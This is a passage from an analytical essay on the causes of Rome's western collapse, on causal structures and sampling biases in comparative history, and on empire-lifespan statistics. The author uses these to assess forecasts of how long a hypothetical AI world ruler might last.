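In Heather's view, the new element came from outside the empire, in two stages. In the third century a new dynasty, the Sasanians, united what are now Iran and Iraq and inflicted three huge defeats on Rome. The Romans contained this threat by about 300, but from then on roughly a third of their army had to stay on the eastern frontier, and enlarging the army had used up most of the spare tax revenue. Then, from about 375, the Huns drove other peoples across the European frontier in two surges. The Germanic groups among them were larger and better organised than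 those Augustus had fought, partly because several centuries beside rich and aggressive Rome had forced them to change.

The two surges left Visigoths in south-western Gaul and Vandals and Alans in Spain. By Heather's figures, the West had lost half its central field army by 425, and a quarter of its provinces had stopped producing revenue. Without that revenue it could not replace the soldiers, so it could not keep its remaining provinces.

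Goldsworthy doubts that the Persians and the Germanic peoples had become so much more dangerous than before. Tainter objects to all explanations by invasion. Rome had beaten barbarians for centuries, so the defeat of a great state by much smaller peoples itself needs explaining, and he looks for the explanation in Rome's reduced capacity to respond. Heather makes the reverse argument. Rome had always had internal weaknesses, so the explanation must be a stronger enemy. Tainter and Heather each treat the other's cause as a constant and set it aside. This is a mistake if the end of Roman rule in the West required both causes, because a weakness that has existed for centuries can become fatal when a strong enough enemy appears.

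In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), Kyle Harper looks for the earlier causes that moved the Huns and weakened the Romans. He argues that a long drought on the Eurasian steppe pushed the Huns west. He divides the climate into three periods: a warm, wet and stable one until about 150, an unsettled one until about 450, and a cold one until about 700. He combines these with three epidemics. The Antonine plague, probably smallpox, began in 165, the Cyprianic plague in 249, and the Justinianic plague in 541. *Is this the real reason the Roman Empire collapsed?* (Pisa Sánchez, 2025) gives an estimate of five to ten million deaths from the Antonine plague, around 10% of the population.

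The general press liked Harper's book, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *How the Environment Topples Empires* called it "ambitious and convincing". Specialists were much harsher. In the three-part review *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) object to Harper's use of written sources and his analysis of the climate data. They show that historians disagree sharply about the Antonine plague and that Harper left this disagreement out. On the Justinianic plague, they find "rhetorical flourishes but little evidence", and they complain that people rarely make decisions in his account.

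Eisenberg and Lee Mordechai, one of these critics, tested the claim about the Justinianic plague in another way. With their co-authors, they gathered the inscriptions, laws, papyri and mass graves that other scholars had connected with the plague, and concluded that most had no link to it. DNA from skeletons proves that plague bacteria were present, but it does not show how many people died or how their deaths affected the state. The argument has since become partly about method. The historian Mischa Meier accused the critics of expecting everyone to work as they do, which Newfield and Izdebski deny in *Doing history*.

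The plague of 541 cannot explain the end of Roman rule in the West, because it arrived 65 years after Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. For the fifth century, Harper's theory depends mainly on the drought that moved the Huns. Even he argues only that nature made the fall easier, and he rejects the idea that climate made it unavoidable. His account of the western collapse is therefore closer to Heather's than the book's publicity suggests, though it adds drought as a cause of the Huns' movement.

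### How several causes can act together

Most historians of Rome now explain the end of Roman rule in the West by several causes acting together. Lambrecht (2023), in *Die Frage nach Gefährdung und Verfall des Imperium Romanum*, a review of four recent books, contrasts Harper's reliance on the environment with Michael Arnheim's set of causes, which Arnheim sorts separately for West and East. But "several causes acted together" can describe very different situations. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened without one of the causes. The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic.

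**Causes that are needed together.** Suppose that a province falls if, and only if, invaders cross the frontier while the army is away fighting a usurper. Invasion and usurpation each have a 40% chance of happening in a given decade, and neither affects the other. The chance that the province falls is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Preventing either one would reduce that chance to zero, even if the other remained as likely as before.

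It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the loss of Roman rule in the West was due to the invaders. Removing either the invaders or the usurpers would have prevented all of it, so their shares would add up to 200%.

**Either cause is enough.** Now suppose that the province falls if either invaders or a usurper appear, with the same 40% chances. It survives only if both stay away, so the chance that it falls is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Preventing usurpations reduces this only to 40%. In a decade when both appeared, one historian could correctly say that the province would have fallen without the usurper, and another could correctly say the same about the invaders. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined.

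In Heather's account, the causes feed each other. Suppose an empire has a revenue of 100 units, each unit pays for one unit of soldiers, and holding the frontiers takes 90 units of soldiers. In any decade when it has too few soldiers, its neighbours take provinces whose revenue equals the shortfall. Now suppose invaders seize provinces that yield 20 units of revenue.

| Decade | Revenue and soldiers | Shortfall against the 90 needed |
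|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 |

In the fifth decade nothing is left. Without the invasion the empire would have stayed at 100 indefinitely. But if the original invaders vanish in decade 3, the losses continue, because by then other neighbours are exploiting the lack of soldiers. This is close to what happened in the West. The Hunnic empire broke up soon after its king Attila died in 453, but the emperors in Italy kept losing provinces.

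Stopping the process also takes much less help early on. An ally could have stopped it with 10 units in decade 1 but would have needed 40 in decade 3. In 468 the eastern empire sent a huge fleet to recover Carthage and its revenues from the Vandals. The Vandals burned much of the fleet with fire ships, and there was no second attempt on that scale before 476.

The amount of slack also matters. If the empire had needed only 75 units of soldiers, say because it had no Persian frontier to guard, the same invasion would have left it with 80 and nothing more would have happened. It took both the invasion and the Persian frontier to start the process, which then continued without either getting worse. A real collapse can combine all three structures.

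Someone who applies Roman causes to an AI ruler must assume one of these structures, usually without noticing. Suppose an AI ruler never faces a usurper. If usurpers were one of several causes that had to occur together, their absence removes the whole danger from that combination. If each cause was enough alone, their absence removes only a small part of the danger. If the causes fed each other, the outcome depends mostly on whether the ruler has enough in reserve to recover from a first loss, which may not follow from the absence of usurpers.

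### The eastern empire as a comparison

Most of the proposed causes of the western collapse were also present in the eastern half of the empire, which lasted until 1453. A cause that was equally strong in both halves cannot by itself explain why only the western half fell in the fifth century.

The East's survival weakens Gibbon's remarks about Christianity most. The East was at least as Christian as the West, had many monks, and quarrelled more bitterly about doctrine, yet its emperors still raised armies and taxes. Size does not explain the difference well either, since the two courts ruled areas of roughly similar size after 395.

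Tainter has to explain why the same reforms of Diocletian and Constantine, with the same officials and heavy taxes, did not ruin the East as well. One possible reply is that the East was richer and could afford them for longer. Tainter's later work offers another, based on the seventh century, when Arab armies took Syria and Egypt and with them most of the eastern empire's revenue. He argues that the government survived by becoming simpler. In his account, it cut soldiers' pay, supported them from the land where they lived, and managed with fewer officials. Historians dispute when and how it did this. Still, the East lost revenue and soldiers much as Heather describes in the West and came out smaller but intact, so such losses do not have to end in collapse.

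The Justinianic plague struck the East first and probably hardest, yet the eastern state lasted another nine centuries. Harper can answer that the plague helped cause the East's losses in the seventh century. That may be right, but those losses are a different event from the end of Roman rule in the West.

The East faced barbarian attacks too. The Goths who crossed the Danube in 376 killed the eastern emperor Valens and destroyed most of his army at Adrianople in 378. Attila's Huns devastated the Balkans in the 440s and made the eastern government pay them 2,100 pounds of gold a year. So the arrival of the Huns was not enough to bring down a Roman government.

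Civil war passes this test better than the other proposed causes, at least for the fifth century. Usurpers repeatedly fought over the West, while the East had no comparable war for the throne between 400 and 475. The East's later history weakens the case, because generals and courtiers regularly overthrew emperors there for another thousand years and the state usually survived.

The West in the fifth century can also be compared with the West in the third. Between 235 and 284 the empire had constant civil wars, an epidemic, invasions across the Rhine and Danube, a collapsing currency and a Persian army that captured the emperor Valerian. For some years Gaul and Britain had their own emperors. Yet Aurelian had reunited the empire by 274. This combination of causes was not enough to end Roman rule in the third century, so anyone who thinks it was enough in the fifth has to explain what had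 changed. Heather argues that dealing with the third-century crisis had used up the spare revenue.

This does not refute any of the explanations outright, because the two halves also differed in other ways. In the dialogue, Ward-Perkins thinks the East survived mainly because of geography. A narrow stretch of sea separated the Balkans, where the barbarians were, from the rich provinces of Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt. Constantinople guarded the crossing, and from 413 it had new land walls that no attacker breached for centuries. Gibbon made much the same point when he wrote that the city did more to preserve the East than to ruin the West. In the West, no sea protected Gaul or Spain from people who crossed the Rhine on foot, and the Vandals only had to cross the Strait of Gibraltar to reach North Africa.

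The East also had more money. Its government could pay Attila to stay away and still hire soldiers. According to the historian Procopius, the emperor Anastasius left 320,000 pounds of gold in the treasury when he died in 518. A weakness that the East survived may still have helped end Roman rule in the West. Heavy bureaucracy, for instance, could have been one of several causes needed together, including an exposed frontier, which the East lacked.

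The eastern and western halves of the empire also affected each other. Alaric's Goths were an eastern problem until 401, when they moved from the Balkans to Italy. Gibbon accuses the eastern court of watching the West's misfortunes with indifference and perhaps with pleasure. Niccolai argues in *Why Did Rome Fall?* that Constantinople redirected trade and absorbed the empire's wealth, which left the West too poor to defend its frontiers. If so, some of what saved the East also helped to ruin the West, and the East's survival is weaker evidence about why the West fell than it would be if the two had been separate states.

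### Forecasting from one cause or from 210

A single cause is easy to apply to a new case, but each of the main explanations gives a different forecast. If Rome fell because it was too large, a ruler of the whole world looks doomed. If it fell because of stronger enemies outside, the same ruler looks safe, because it would have no outside enemies. Goldsworthy's explanation suggests that a ruler who never faces a disputed succession is more likely to last. On Tainter's, the forecast depends on whether AI systems would keep the cost of administration down. The same event therefore supports a forecast of collapse or of permanence, depending on the preferred cause. Comparison with the East or with the third century also shows that none of these causes was enough alone.

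Gibbon tried this kind of forecast himself. Having explained the fall of Rome, he asked whether Europe in his own day was in danger of the same fate, and gave three reasons why it was not:

- The northern lands that had once sent out wandering tribes now contained settled and civilised kingdoms.
- Europe had many governments, so one foolish ruler could no longer ruin everything.
- Gunpowder and fortifications gave advanced societies a decisive advantage over nomads.

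Gibbon argued from causes about 250 years ago, and on its own terms his argument succeeded, since no nomadic people has overrun Europe. He also allowed that a new enemy might come from some obscure people. But Europe's worst disasters since then, from the Napoleonic Wars to the two world wars, came from the civilised states he was counting on, and gunpowder made them worse. His second reason, that Europe was protected by not having a single ruler, is awkward for anyone who hopes that a single world ruler would be stable.

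A long list has the opposite defect. It excludes hardly anything, because a large state almost always has some of the faults on it. Suppose that each of 20 causes is present in any large state half the time, independently of the others. Only about one state in a million would have none of them. After a collapse, a historian could always find several causes on the list, but could have found about as many in the same state a century earlier, when it was doing well. Wirth observes that one would have to multiply the 210 causes with one another to see all the possibilities. Counting only whether each cause is present or absent gives about 1.6 × 10⁶³ combinations, and Rome is an example of one of them.

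*Economic Collapse as Deinstitutionalization Process* tries to make such a list more useful by reducing hundreds of claims about Rome to five linked mechanisms: falling population, shrinking trade, weakening power to enforce rules, internal shocks, and external shocks. It suggests that the result could have predictive power. The paper clearly describes how these causes feed each other, but it does not state how strong each link is, so nobody can use it to work out whether a given loss of population would lead to collapse or to a bad decade followed by recovery.

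Michele Salzman, another contributor to *Why Did Rome Fall?*, concludes from Demandt's list that historians need to measure causation better. For a forecast, the useful measure of a cause's weight is how much less likely collapse would have been without it, with everything else unchanged. These weights need not add up to 100%, as the example of the invaders and the usurper shows. They also depend on other conditions, so civil war would have a different weight in 410, with invaders in Gaul, than in 350.

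To estimate how much each cause contributed, a historian needs cases in which one cause was present without the others, including cases where the state survived. Rome provides the western collapse, the eastern survival and the recovery after the third century. These three cases, two of them closely connected, are too few to separate the effects of five causes, let alone 210.

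## Which empires are counted and which are left out

Rome alone provides too few cases, so a forecaster has to look at other empires too. A poor choice of empires can determine the result before anyone has studied them.

Lists of empires go wrong in two common ways. Selection on the outcome means choosing empires because they ended in the way one wants to explain, which leaves no others for comparison. Survivorship bias arises when only the empires that lasted or left records can be studied. Researchers can correct selection on the outcome by adding the missing empires, but they often cannot correct survivorship bias because the missing empires left no trace.

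### Studying only the states that fell

Suppose 50 of 100 states fell, and 40 of the fallen states had distant frontiers. A historian who studied only the fallen states might blame the frontiers. But if 40 of the 50 survivors also had distant frontiers, then 40 of the 80 states with distant frontiers fell, as did 10 of the 20 without them. The risk was 50% either way, so distant frontiers made no difference.

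The historian would have found that 40 of the 50 fallen states had distant frontiers whatever the survivors were like. The table shows three possibilities for the survivors.

| Survivors with distant frontiers | Share that fell among states with distant frontiers | Share that fell among states without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 40 of 50 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
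| 50 of 50 | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

In the last row distant frontiers go with survival, perhaps because only strong states can acquire them.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how studying only successful cases can mislead researchers. A popular explanation of rapid growth in poor countries rested on studies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control of trade unions, so scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Across this larger sample, repression explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Many slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as much. As Geddes points out,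 the scores are rough and so simple a test cannot disprove the theory, but it does remove the evidence that had made the theory look convincing.

Choosing cases by region can cause the same trouble. Among seven East Asian countries, repression explained 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew unusually fast on average, so choosing countries from that region in effect selected for growth. Drawing empires only from western Europe carries a similar risk, since no later state ruled as much of that region for as long as Rome did.

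Geddes's second example is closer to the question of why empires fall. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad, which pushed governments into reforms that split the ruling class. Skocpol compared these countries with a few that had no revolution, such as Japan and Prussia, but not on the effect of foreign pressure. Geddes therefore took nine Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary, and looked for wars in which a country was defeated and was also invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, and only Bolivia's, in 1935, was. The countries were not a random sample, and Geddes does not claim to have refuted Skocpol, but foreign pressure was evidently much more common than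 revolution. Foreign pressure is also much more common than the fall of empires. The Roman Empire, for example, survived invasions in the third century.

This objection applies to the argument from causes. Disputed successions troubled many of the empires that fell, but an AI ruler's freedom from them is a reason to expect longer rule only if they were less common in states that lasted. For some causes, even a complete list of past states would not help. Every ruler so far has been mortal, so past states cannot show how much longer a state would last under a ruler who did not age.

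A study can also go wrong by stopping at an unusual moment. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile using figures that ended in 1961, after a conservative government had cut the rate from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. He suggested that the competing groups in Chilean society would learn that they gained nothing from inflation. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no sign of such learning.

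The claim that every empire has fallen also depends on the date at which it is judged. It would have been false in 1900, when the British, French, Russian, Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman and Qing Chinese empires all existed. Four of these six had gone by the end of 1922, and Britain and France gave up most of their colonies in the decades after 1945. Since then governments have also stopped calling their states empires. Russia and China still rule many formerly separate peoples from one centre, so by a common definition they are empires that have not fallen.

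Geddes thinks studies of selected cases are still useful because they show in detail how something happened and suggest explanations for others to test. Heather's account is useful in this way. It describes how lost provinces led to lost soldiers and then to more lost provinces, a process that could destroy a state, but it does not show how often states recover from such losses.

### The dispute over Diamond's *Collapse*

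Books about collapse mostly study societies that collapsed. The best known, Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), does better than most because it compares societies that failed, such as the Norse in Greenland and the people of Easter Island, with others that looked after their land, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Publishing Archaeology's *Jared Diamond* (2010), a blog post by an archaeologist, praises Diamond for applying one clear model to a variety of cases but finds serious errors and omissions in the book. Geddes's verdict on Skocpol's extra cases also applies to Diamond's. A few contrasting cases chosen by an author are much better than none, but they are weaker evidence than a larger number chosen at random.

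*Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, collects responses to Diamond by archaeologists, anthropologists and historians. Some of the disagreement is about facts. One contributor, Terry Hunt, has argued that rats did much of the damage to Easter Island's forest and that the population crashed only after Europeans arrived. If Hunt is right, Diamond included Easter Island for the wrong reason.

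The two books also define collapse differently. Diamond defines it as a drastic decrease in population or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. McAnany and Yoffee quote the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, who wrote that collapse seldom happens if it means the complete end of a political system and the civilisation around it. Organikos' *Resilience, or Failure?* (2011), a blog post that compares the books, fairly objects that McAnany and Yoffee cannot refute Diamond by using a stricter definition than his. The cities of the southern Maya lowlands lost their kings and most of their people by about 900, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today, so the Maya collapsed by Diamond's definition but not by Eisenstadt's.

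Defining collapse as a loss of population or as the end of a civilisation doesn't quite suit a forecast about AI rule, since a ruler can survive a loss of population and a civilisation can outlast its ruler. *Questioning Collapse* may be right that peoples and cultures are resilient, but this isn't evidence that governments are.

Much of the public quarrel was about conduct. Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature* in February 2010 and accused its contributors of factual errors. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010), in *Requesting Full Disclosure and Correction of Factual Errors*, replied that his piece only pretended to be an impartial review. iMediaEthics' *Jared Diamond reviews book about himself in Nature (Journal)* (2010) complained that Diamond had not made clear that the book directly criticized his own *Collapse*. The complaint was reasonable but has no bearing on which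 side is right about the past. Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), an anthropologist's review, finds the criticism of Diamond extremely compelling, particularly on theory, but thinks the contributors did little to help a general reader. The dispute has limited weight for forecasts about empires, because Easter Island and Norse Greenland were small societies that ruled nobody else.

### Crises that did not end in collapse

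Researchers can avoid selecting on the outcome by starting from an earlier event, such as a crisis, and including every case whether or not collapse followed. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a database of 168 crises. The team, which includes Peter Turchin, a leading advocate of testing theories of history with data, thought earlier work had relied too heavily on a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome.

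The researchers define a crisis as a period of turmoil in a society's politics, economy or culture, often with a violent struggle for power. The cases range from prehistoric to post-industrial times and include simple and complex societies from many parts of the world. For each crisis, they recorded the same set of possible causes and consequences. The consequences occurred during the crisis or soon after and included wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms.

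The researchers found that the consequences of crises varied greatly, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable, so knowing that a crisis had one bad result is little help in guessing whether it had another. They conclude that there was no typical crisis. This counts against taking Rome as the model for how large states end, since the Roman combination of events is only one of many that occurred.

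Mistakes in the historical data weaken correlations between the consequences of crises, so some real patterns may be missing. The sample also consists entirely of crises, so it can help show why some ended worse than others, but not why some states avoided a crisis for centuries.

The outcome of a crisis may still depend on conditions that existed before it. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) argues that long-standing social and cultural structures affect how societies respond to changes in climate, with some adapting and others falling into violence or collapse. This is compatible with the later result, because earlier conditions can influence two consequences that are unrelated to each other.

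Several of the same researchers have also studied four crises that governments managed to defuse. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, their summary for the European money and finance forum SUERF, describes such cases as rare. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where several of them work, all four states had gained territory in the preceding decades, which gave them extra resources to pay for reforms and manage unrest. If a government needs recent conquests to get through a crisis, a ruler of the whole world would be at a disadvantage because it would have nothing left to conquer.

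But the four cases were chosen because they ended well, so the finding has the same weakness as the historian's finding about distant frontiers. Many states that collapsed had also conquered territory a few decades earlier. Learning whether expansion helps would require comparing how often it came before crises that ended well and crises that ended badly. The researchers' advice that ruling classes should give up some privileges early to gain stability later is plausible, but four successes cannot show how often elites made concessions and lost power anyway.

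There may also have been more successes than were recorded. If a government deals with a problem early enough, nobody riots and no chronicler writes about it, so the episode never gets into a database of crises.

### Empires that left little trace

Survivorship bias makes empires seem to last longer than they did. Suppose that of 100 empires, 40 broke up after an average of 20 years and 60 lasted an average of 200 years. The average lifespan is 128 years. If records survive for all 60 of the long-lived empires but only 10 of the others, the average lifespan in the records is 174 years, and only 14% of the recorded empires broke up early, compared with 40% of all the empires.

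Some short-lived empires have surely left no record, though nobody can say how many. A conqueror who ruled a few neighbouring peoples for fifteen years had little time to build monuments, strike coins or pay historians. We know of some brief empires because literate neighbours wrote about them. In 260 a Roman general named Postumus founded a separate empire in Gaul, which lasted until 274, and the rulers of Palmyra in Syria briefly held Egypt at about the same time. Roman writers mentioned both and their coins survive, yet popular lists of fallen empires usually leave them out. Without written records, even a large state can be hard to classify. Archaeologists still disagree about whether the Wari, who built planned towns across the Peruvian highlands between about 600 and 1000, ruled an empire.

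Selecting only empires that fell makes collapse look certain, whereas leaving out short-lived ones makes empires look more durable than they were. These errors do not cancel out, because one concerns whether empires end and the other concerns how long they last. Someone who applies the average lifespan of famous empires to a newly established AI ruler will probably underestimate the risk of collapse in its early years, when many of the forgotten empires must have failed.

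Poor records can also make an empire seem shorter-lived than it was. If an empire's first surviving document was written a century after its founding, a historian who treats that document as the start will underestimate the empire's lifespan by a century. Missing records can therefore distort lifespans in either direction.

### Missing records in the Big Gods study

A well-known example from the history of religion shows how much this decision can matter. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped small societies grow into large ones. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and a large team, including Turchin, published a test of this idea in *Nature*, using Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. They reported that such gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people,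 which would mean they came too late to have caused the growth.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the data behind this result in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. The databank had no information about moralising gods for 490 of the 801 observations (61%). Whitehouse's team counted all 490 blanks as definite absences in its analysis without saying so in the article. Most of the blanks came from smaller societies. For the 12 regions in the main test, the databank had only one known absence of moralising gods before their first recorded appearance.

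In the supplement to their article, Beheim and colleagues set out what has to happen before a belief can appear in the databank:

1. A community has to hold the belief.
2. Someone has to write it down in enough detail, which requires either local writing or a literate visitor.
3. The document has to survive.
4. Modern scholars have to find it, read it correctly and describe it.
5. The databank's researchers have to come across that description and enter it accurately.

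Each step can make the recorded date too late or lose the evidence. In Hawaii, the first records of moralising gods date from the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, but comparison with other Polynesian societies suggests that the belief was much older.

Beheim and colleagues then repeated the analysis with each first appearance of moralising gods moved back by a century. This reversed the main result, so that the gods came before the fastest growth in social complexity. They also tried three standard ways of handling missing data, including leaving out the blanks, and all three made moralising gods likely in societies far smaller than a million people. Their model put the first appearance of these gods about 960 years before the first records, with a wide margin of error.

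These results do not establish the opposite conclusion. Leaving out the missing values also introduces bias, because people seldom write down that they do *not* believe in something, so nearly all the known values recorded belief as present. When the six regions where the gods had arrived with conquerors or missionaries were removed, there was no clear difference in growth before and after the gods appeared until the dates were moved back by three centuries. The safest conclusion is that the 2019 data could not settle the question.

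Whitehouse's team retracted the article in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) quotes in full, they accept that they should have marked some of the values as absent or inferred absent in the databank, instead of converting blanks during the analysis. They also say that their original conclusions still stand. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected mainly to the team's silence about how much data was missing, and less to the conclusion.

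In a new analysis of expanded data, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) again find that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralising gods. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, say that war and productive farming drove both. Some critics replied that the new "inferred absent" entries still lacked a basis in the historical record. Turchin and colleagues answer that the critics overlooked more than 400 pages of published explanations for these entries. The dispute is now about whether particular inferences are sound, which historians can check region by region because the blanks are no longer hidden in the computer code.

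Researchers who use a database of empires can go wrong by treating a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. Suppose they want to know whether succession disputes shorten an empire's life, and they count every empire with no recorded dispute as having had none. Historians know most about large, long-lived, literate empires, so these will have the most recorded disputes. Disputes will then seem to go with long life, even if they actually shorten it.

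Beheim and colleagues found another error in the Seshat data that matters for counting empires. When an empire conquered a region, the databank gave the region the characteristics of the whole empire, so the populations of Sogdiana, in Central Asia, and two regions of South Asia appeared to jump from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century. Researchers have to decide whether each row of data represents a place, a people, a dynasty or a state, and their choice can change the result.

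### How many empires China had

China is the hardest case when deciding which empires to count. The Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BC and fell within fifteen years. By the conventional list, eight more dynasties ruled all or most of China before the last emperor abdicated in 1912: the Han, Western Jin, Sui, Tang, Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing. The table shows three ways of counting the same history.

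| How China is counted | Failures | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Each dynasty is a separate empire | 9 | About 200 years on average |
| One empire with interruptions | 1 | 2,132 years |
| One state that still exists | 0 | More than 2,200 years so far |

There are reasons to count China's dynasties as separate empires and reasons to count them as one. They had different ruling families, often different capitals, and sometimes foreign rulers, as with the Mongol Yuan and the Manchu Qing. But later dynasties regarded themselves as heirs of the earlier ones and kept many of their offices and much of their law. The People's Republic abolished much of this, but it governs most of the territory that the Qing held.

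The dynasties also ended in very different ways. After the Han lost power in 220, rival states divided the country for sixty years. The Western Jin briefly reunited it but lost the north in 316, and the division then lasted until 589. The fall of the Tang in 907 led to another seven decades of division. By contrast, the Qin, Sui, Yuan and Ming each gave way within a few decades to a new dynasty that ruled much the same area. Counting all of these as collapses equates a change of ruling family with almost three centuries of division.

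The right way to count depends on the forecast. If the question is whether a particular ruler would stay in power, each dynasty should count as a separate case, and all nine fell. If the question is whether the world would stay under some form of AI rule, China's history as a whole is the better comparison, because one AI ruler might replace another as the Tang replaced the Sui. The world could then be under AI rule for thousands of years even if no single ruler lasted more than a few centuries. However, some of the new dynasties came from beyond China's borders, and a world ruler would have no outsiders to replace it.

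### A single run of history

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel asks why Europe was not repeatedly reunified as China was. Several rulers tried to reassemble something like the western Roman empire, including Justinian in the sixth century, Charlemagne around 800 and Napoleon a thousand years later, but none succeeded for long. Scheidel examines what stopped each of them and puts much weight on geography, including western Europe's distance from the Eurasian steppe. Large empires tended to form near the steppe, where mounted nomads threatened farming states.

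Scheidel's explanation may well be right, but it is very hard to test because Europe after 476 happened only once. If there was an even chance of a second Rome, half of all possible histories would lack one, and ours would be an ordinary example. The absence of a second Rome therefore does not show that one was unlikely. Similarly, we cannot tell from the western empire's fall whether its chance of falling in the fifth century was 30% or 90%.

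One response is to build a model of history and run it again with changes. James Bennett did this in a simulation of Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and 1500 AD, which he published in 2022. As Bennett, in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, explains, the model works roughly as follows:

1. Farming states expand by war until they can no longer supply their armies over the distance.
2. Their warriors then turn from foreign wars to civil wars, and new states appear.
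3. Nomads demand tribute from the states near them, at the times and places, and with the severity, that historians have estimated.
4. Pressure from the nomads makes the states' armies more effective, and much larger empires become possible.

The simulation produces huge empires at about the right times, including the Persian, Roman and Han Chinese empires. Bennett then changed the starting conditions. In one run, the first farming states appeared in the Mekong and Ganges valleys instead of Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China. Very large empires west of Persia arose about 600 years later than they did in history, and the first Chinese empire came from the south. No Persian empire formed at all, because that region had already filled up with small states of similar strength, and none could use the new military technology before its neighbours copied it.

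If the model is roughly right, the same military changes spread from the steppe to one region after another, so the rise and fall of Persia, Rome and Han China were partly connected. A list of fifty empires then contains much less information than fifty independent cases would. Bennett also finds, in both the historical data and the simulation, that very large empires lasted about as long as smaller ones before they collapsed from within, so size apparently neither prevented civil war nor greatly hastened it. This seems to count against Gibbon's view that Rome declined because of its "immoderate greatness".

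The alternative histories depend on the model's assumptions. Bennett took the timing and strength of the nomad threat from real history, so the model's match with that history is less impressive than if the simulation had generated the threat itself. The model also leaves out epidemics, which Harper thinks weakened Rome. A different set of rules might match the past equally well but give different results when the starting conditions change.

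A reader asked Bennett what the program would show if it ran into the future. He answered that in its present form it would show nothing useful and would probably fail even for the century after 1500, because new military, industrial and financial technologies changed how states rose and fell.

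## Empire lifespans, cycles and the forecasts made from them

Bennett's simulation relied on a theory of why states rise and fall. A simpler method uses only dates. Researchers list past states, work out how long each lasted, and study the lifespans much as an insurer studies the ages at which customers die. The argument from precedent depends on figures like these, though people who make it rarely state them.

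### Hazard and survival curves

The hazard is the chance that a state still standing ends in the next year. A survival curve shows the share of states still standing at each age. If 100 states begin together and the hazard is always 1%, about 99 remain after one year, 90 after ten years and 37 after a hundred.

Anyone who knows the hazard at every age can calculate the survival curve. The textbook chapter *Survival Models* gives the formula S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where S(t) is the chance of surviving to age t, e is about 2.718, and H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazards up to that age. If the hazard is a constant h, then H(t) is h × t and the average lifespan is 1/h. A hazard of 1% a year, for example, means an average lifespan of 100 years.

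*A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* explains the three types of survival curve that biologists distinguish. Humans have a Type I curve, because few die young and the risk climbs with age. According to a Washington State University press release, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. In a Type II curve the risk is the same at every age. In a Type III curve most deaths come early, and those who survive youth are fairly safe. If states followed Type III, a new AI ruler would be in most danger at the start, whereas under Type I its early years would be the safest.

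### Constant risk in Arbesman's empires

Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) applied this method to 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Taagepera noted that few states have lasted a thousand years. Arbesman found a Type II curve, meaning that an empire's chance of ending did not depend on its age, and an average lifespan of about 220 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* welcomed the paper as an elegant way to quantify something people probably already knew.

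If the hazard is constant, an average lifespan of 220 years gives a hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45% a year. The chance of lasting 500 years is then e^(−500/220), about 10%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), about 1%. Statisticians call such a process memoryless, because an empire that has already lasted 500 years has the same 10% chance of lasting another 500 as a new empire has of lasting its first 500. Of 41 such empires, about four should reach 500 years, and there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one reaches 1,000.

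Arbesman compared empires with biological species and business firms, whose lifespans follow similar curves. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) attributes the similarity to competition. An empire does not become safer with experience, because its neighbours are adapting too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. If competition is why an empire's risk of collapse stays constant as it ages, that risk is a poor guide to how long an AI ruler with no neighbours would last.

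Ciliberti also repeated the test with a larger set of 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years, the median was 210, and the standard deviation was 310. In a memoryless distribution, the median should be about 69% of the average, which here would be 207 years, and the standard deviation should equal the average. A formal test found no significant difference between the data and a memoryless curve, though as Ciliberti points out, this does not prove that the curve is right. The test was also lenient, unless he corrected for having taken the average that defines the curve from the same 168 empires.

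He then estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones tended to shrink before the end. Counting modern countries is a crude measure, since it treats Russia and Belgium alike. But if the pattern is real, many empires ended without any earlier loss of territory to serve as a warning.

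### Risk that rises with age

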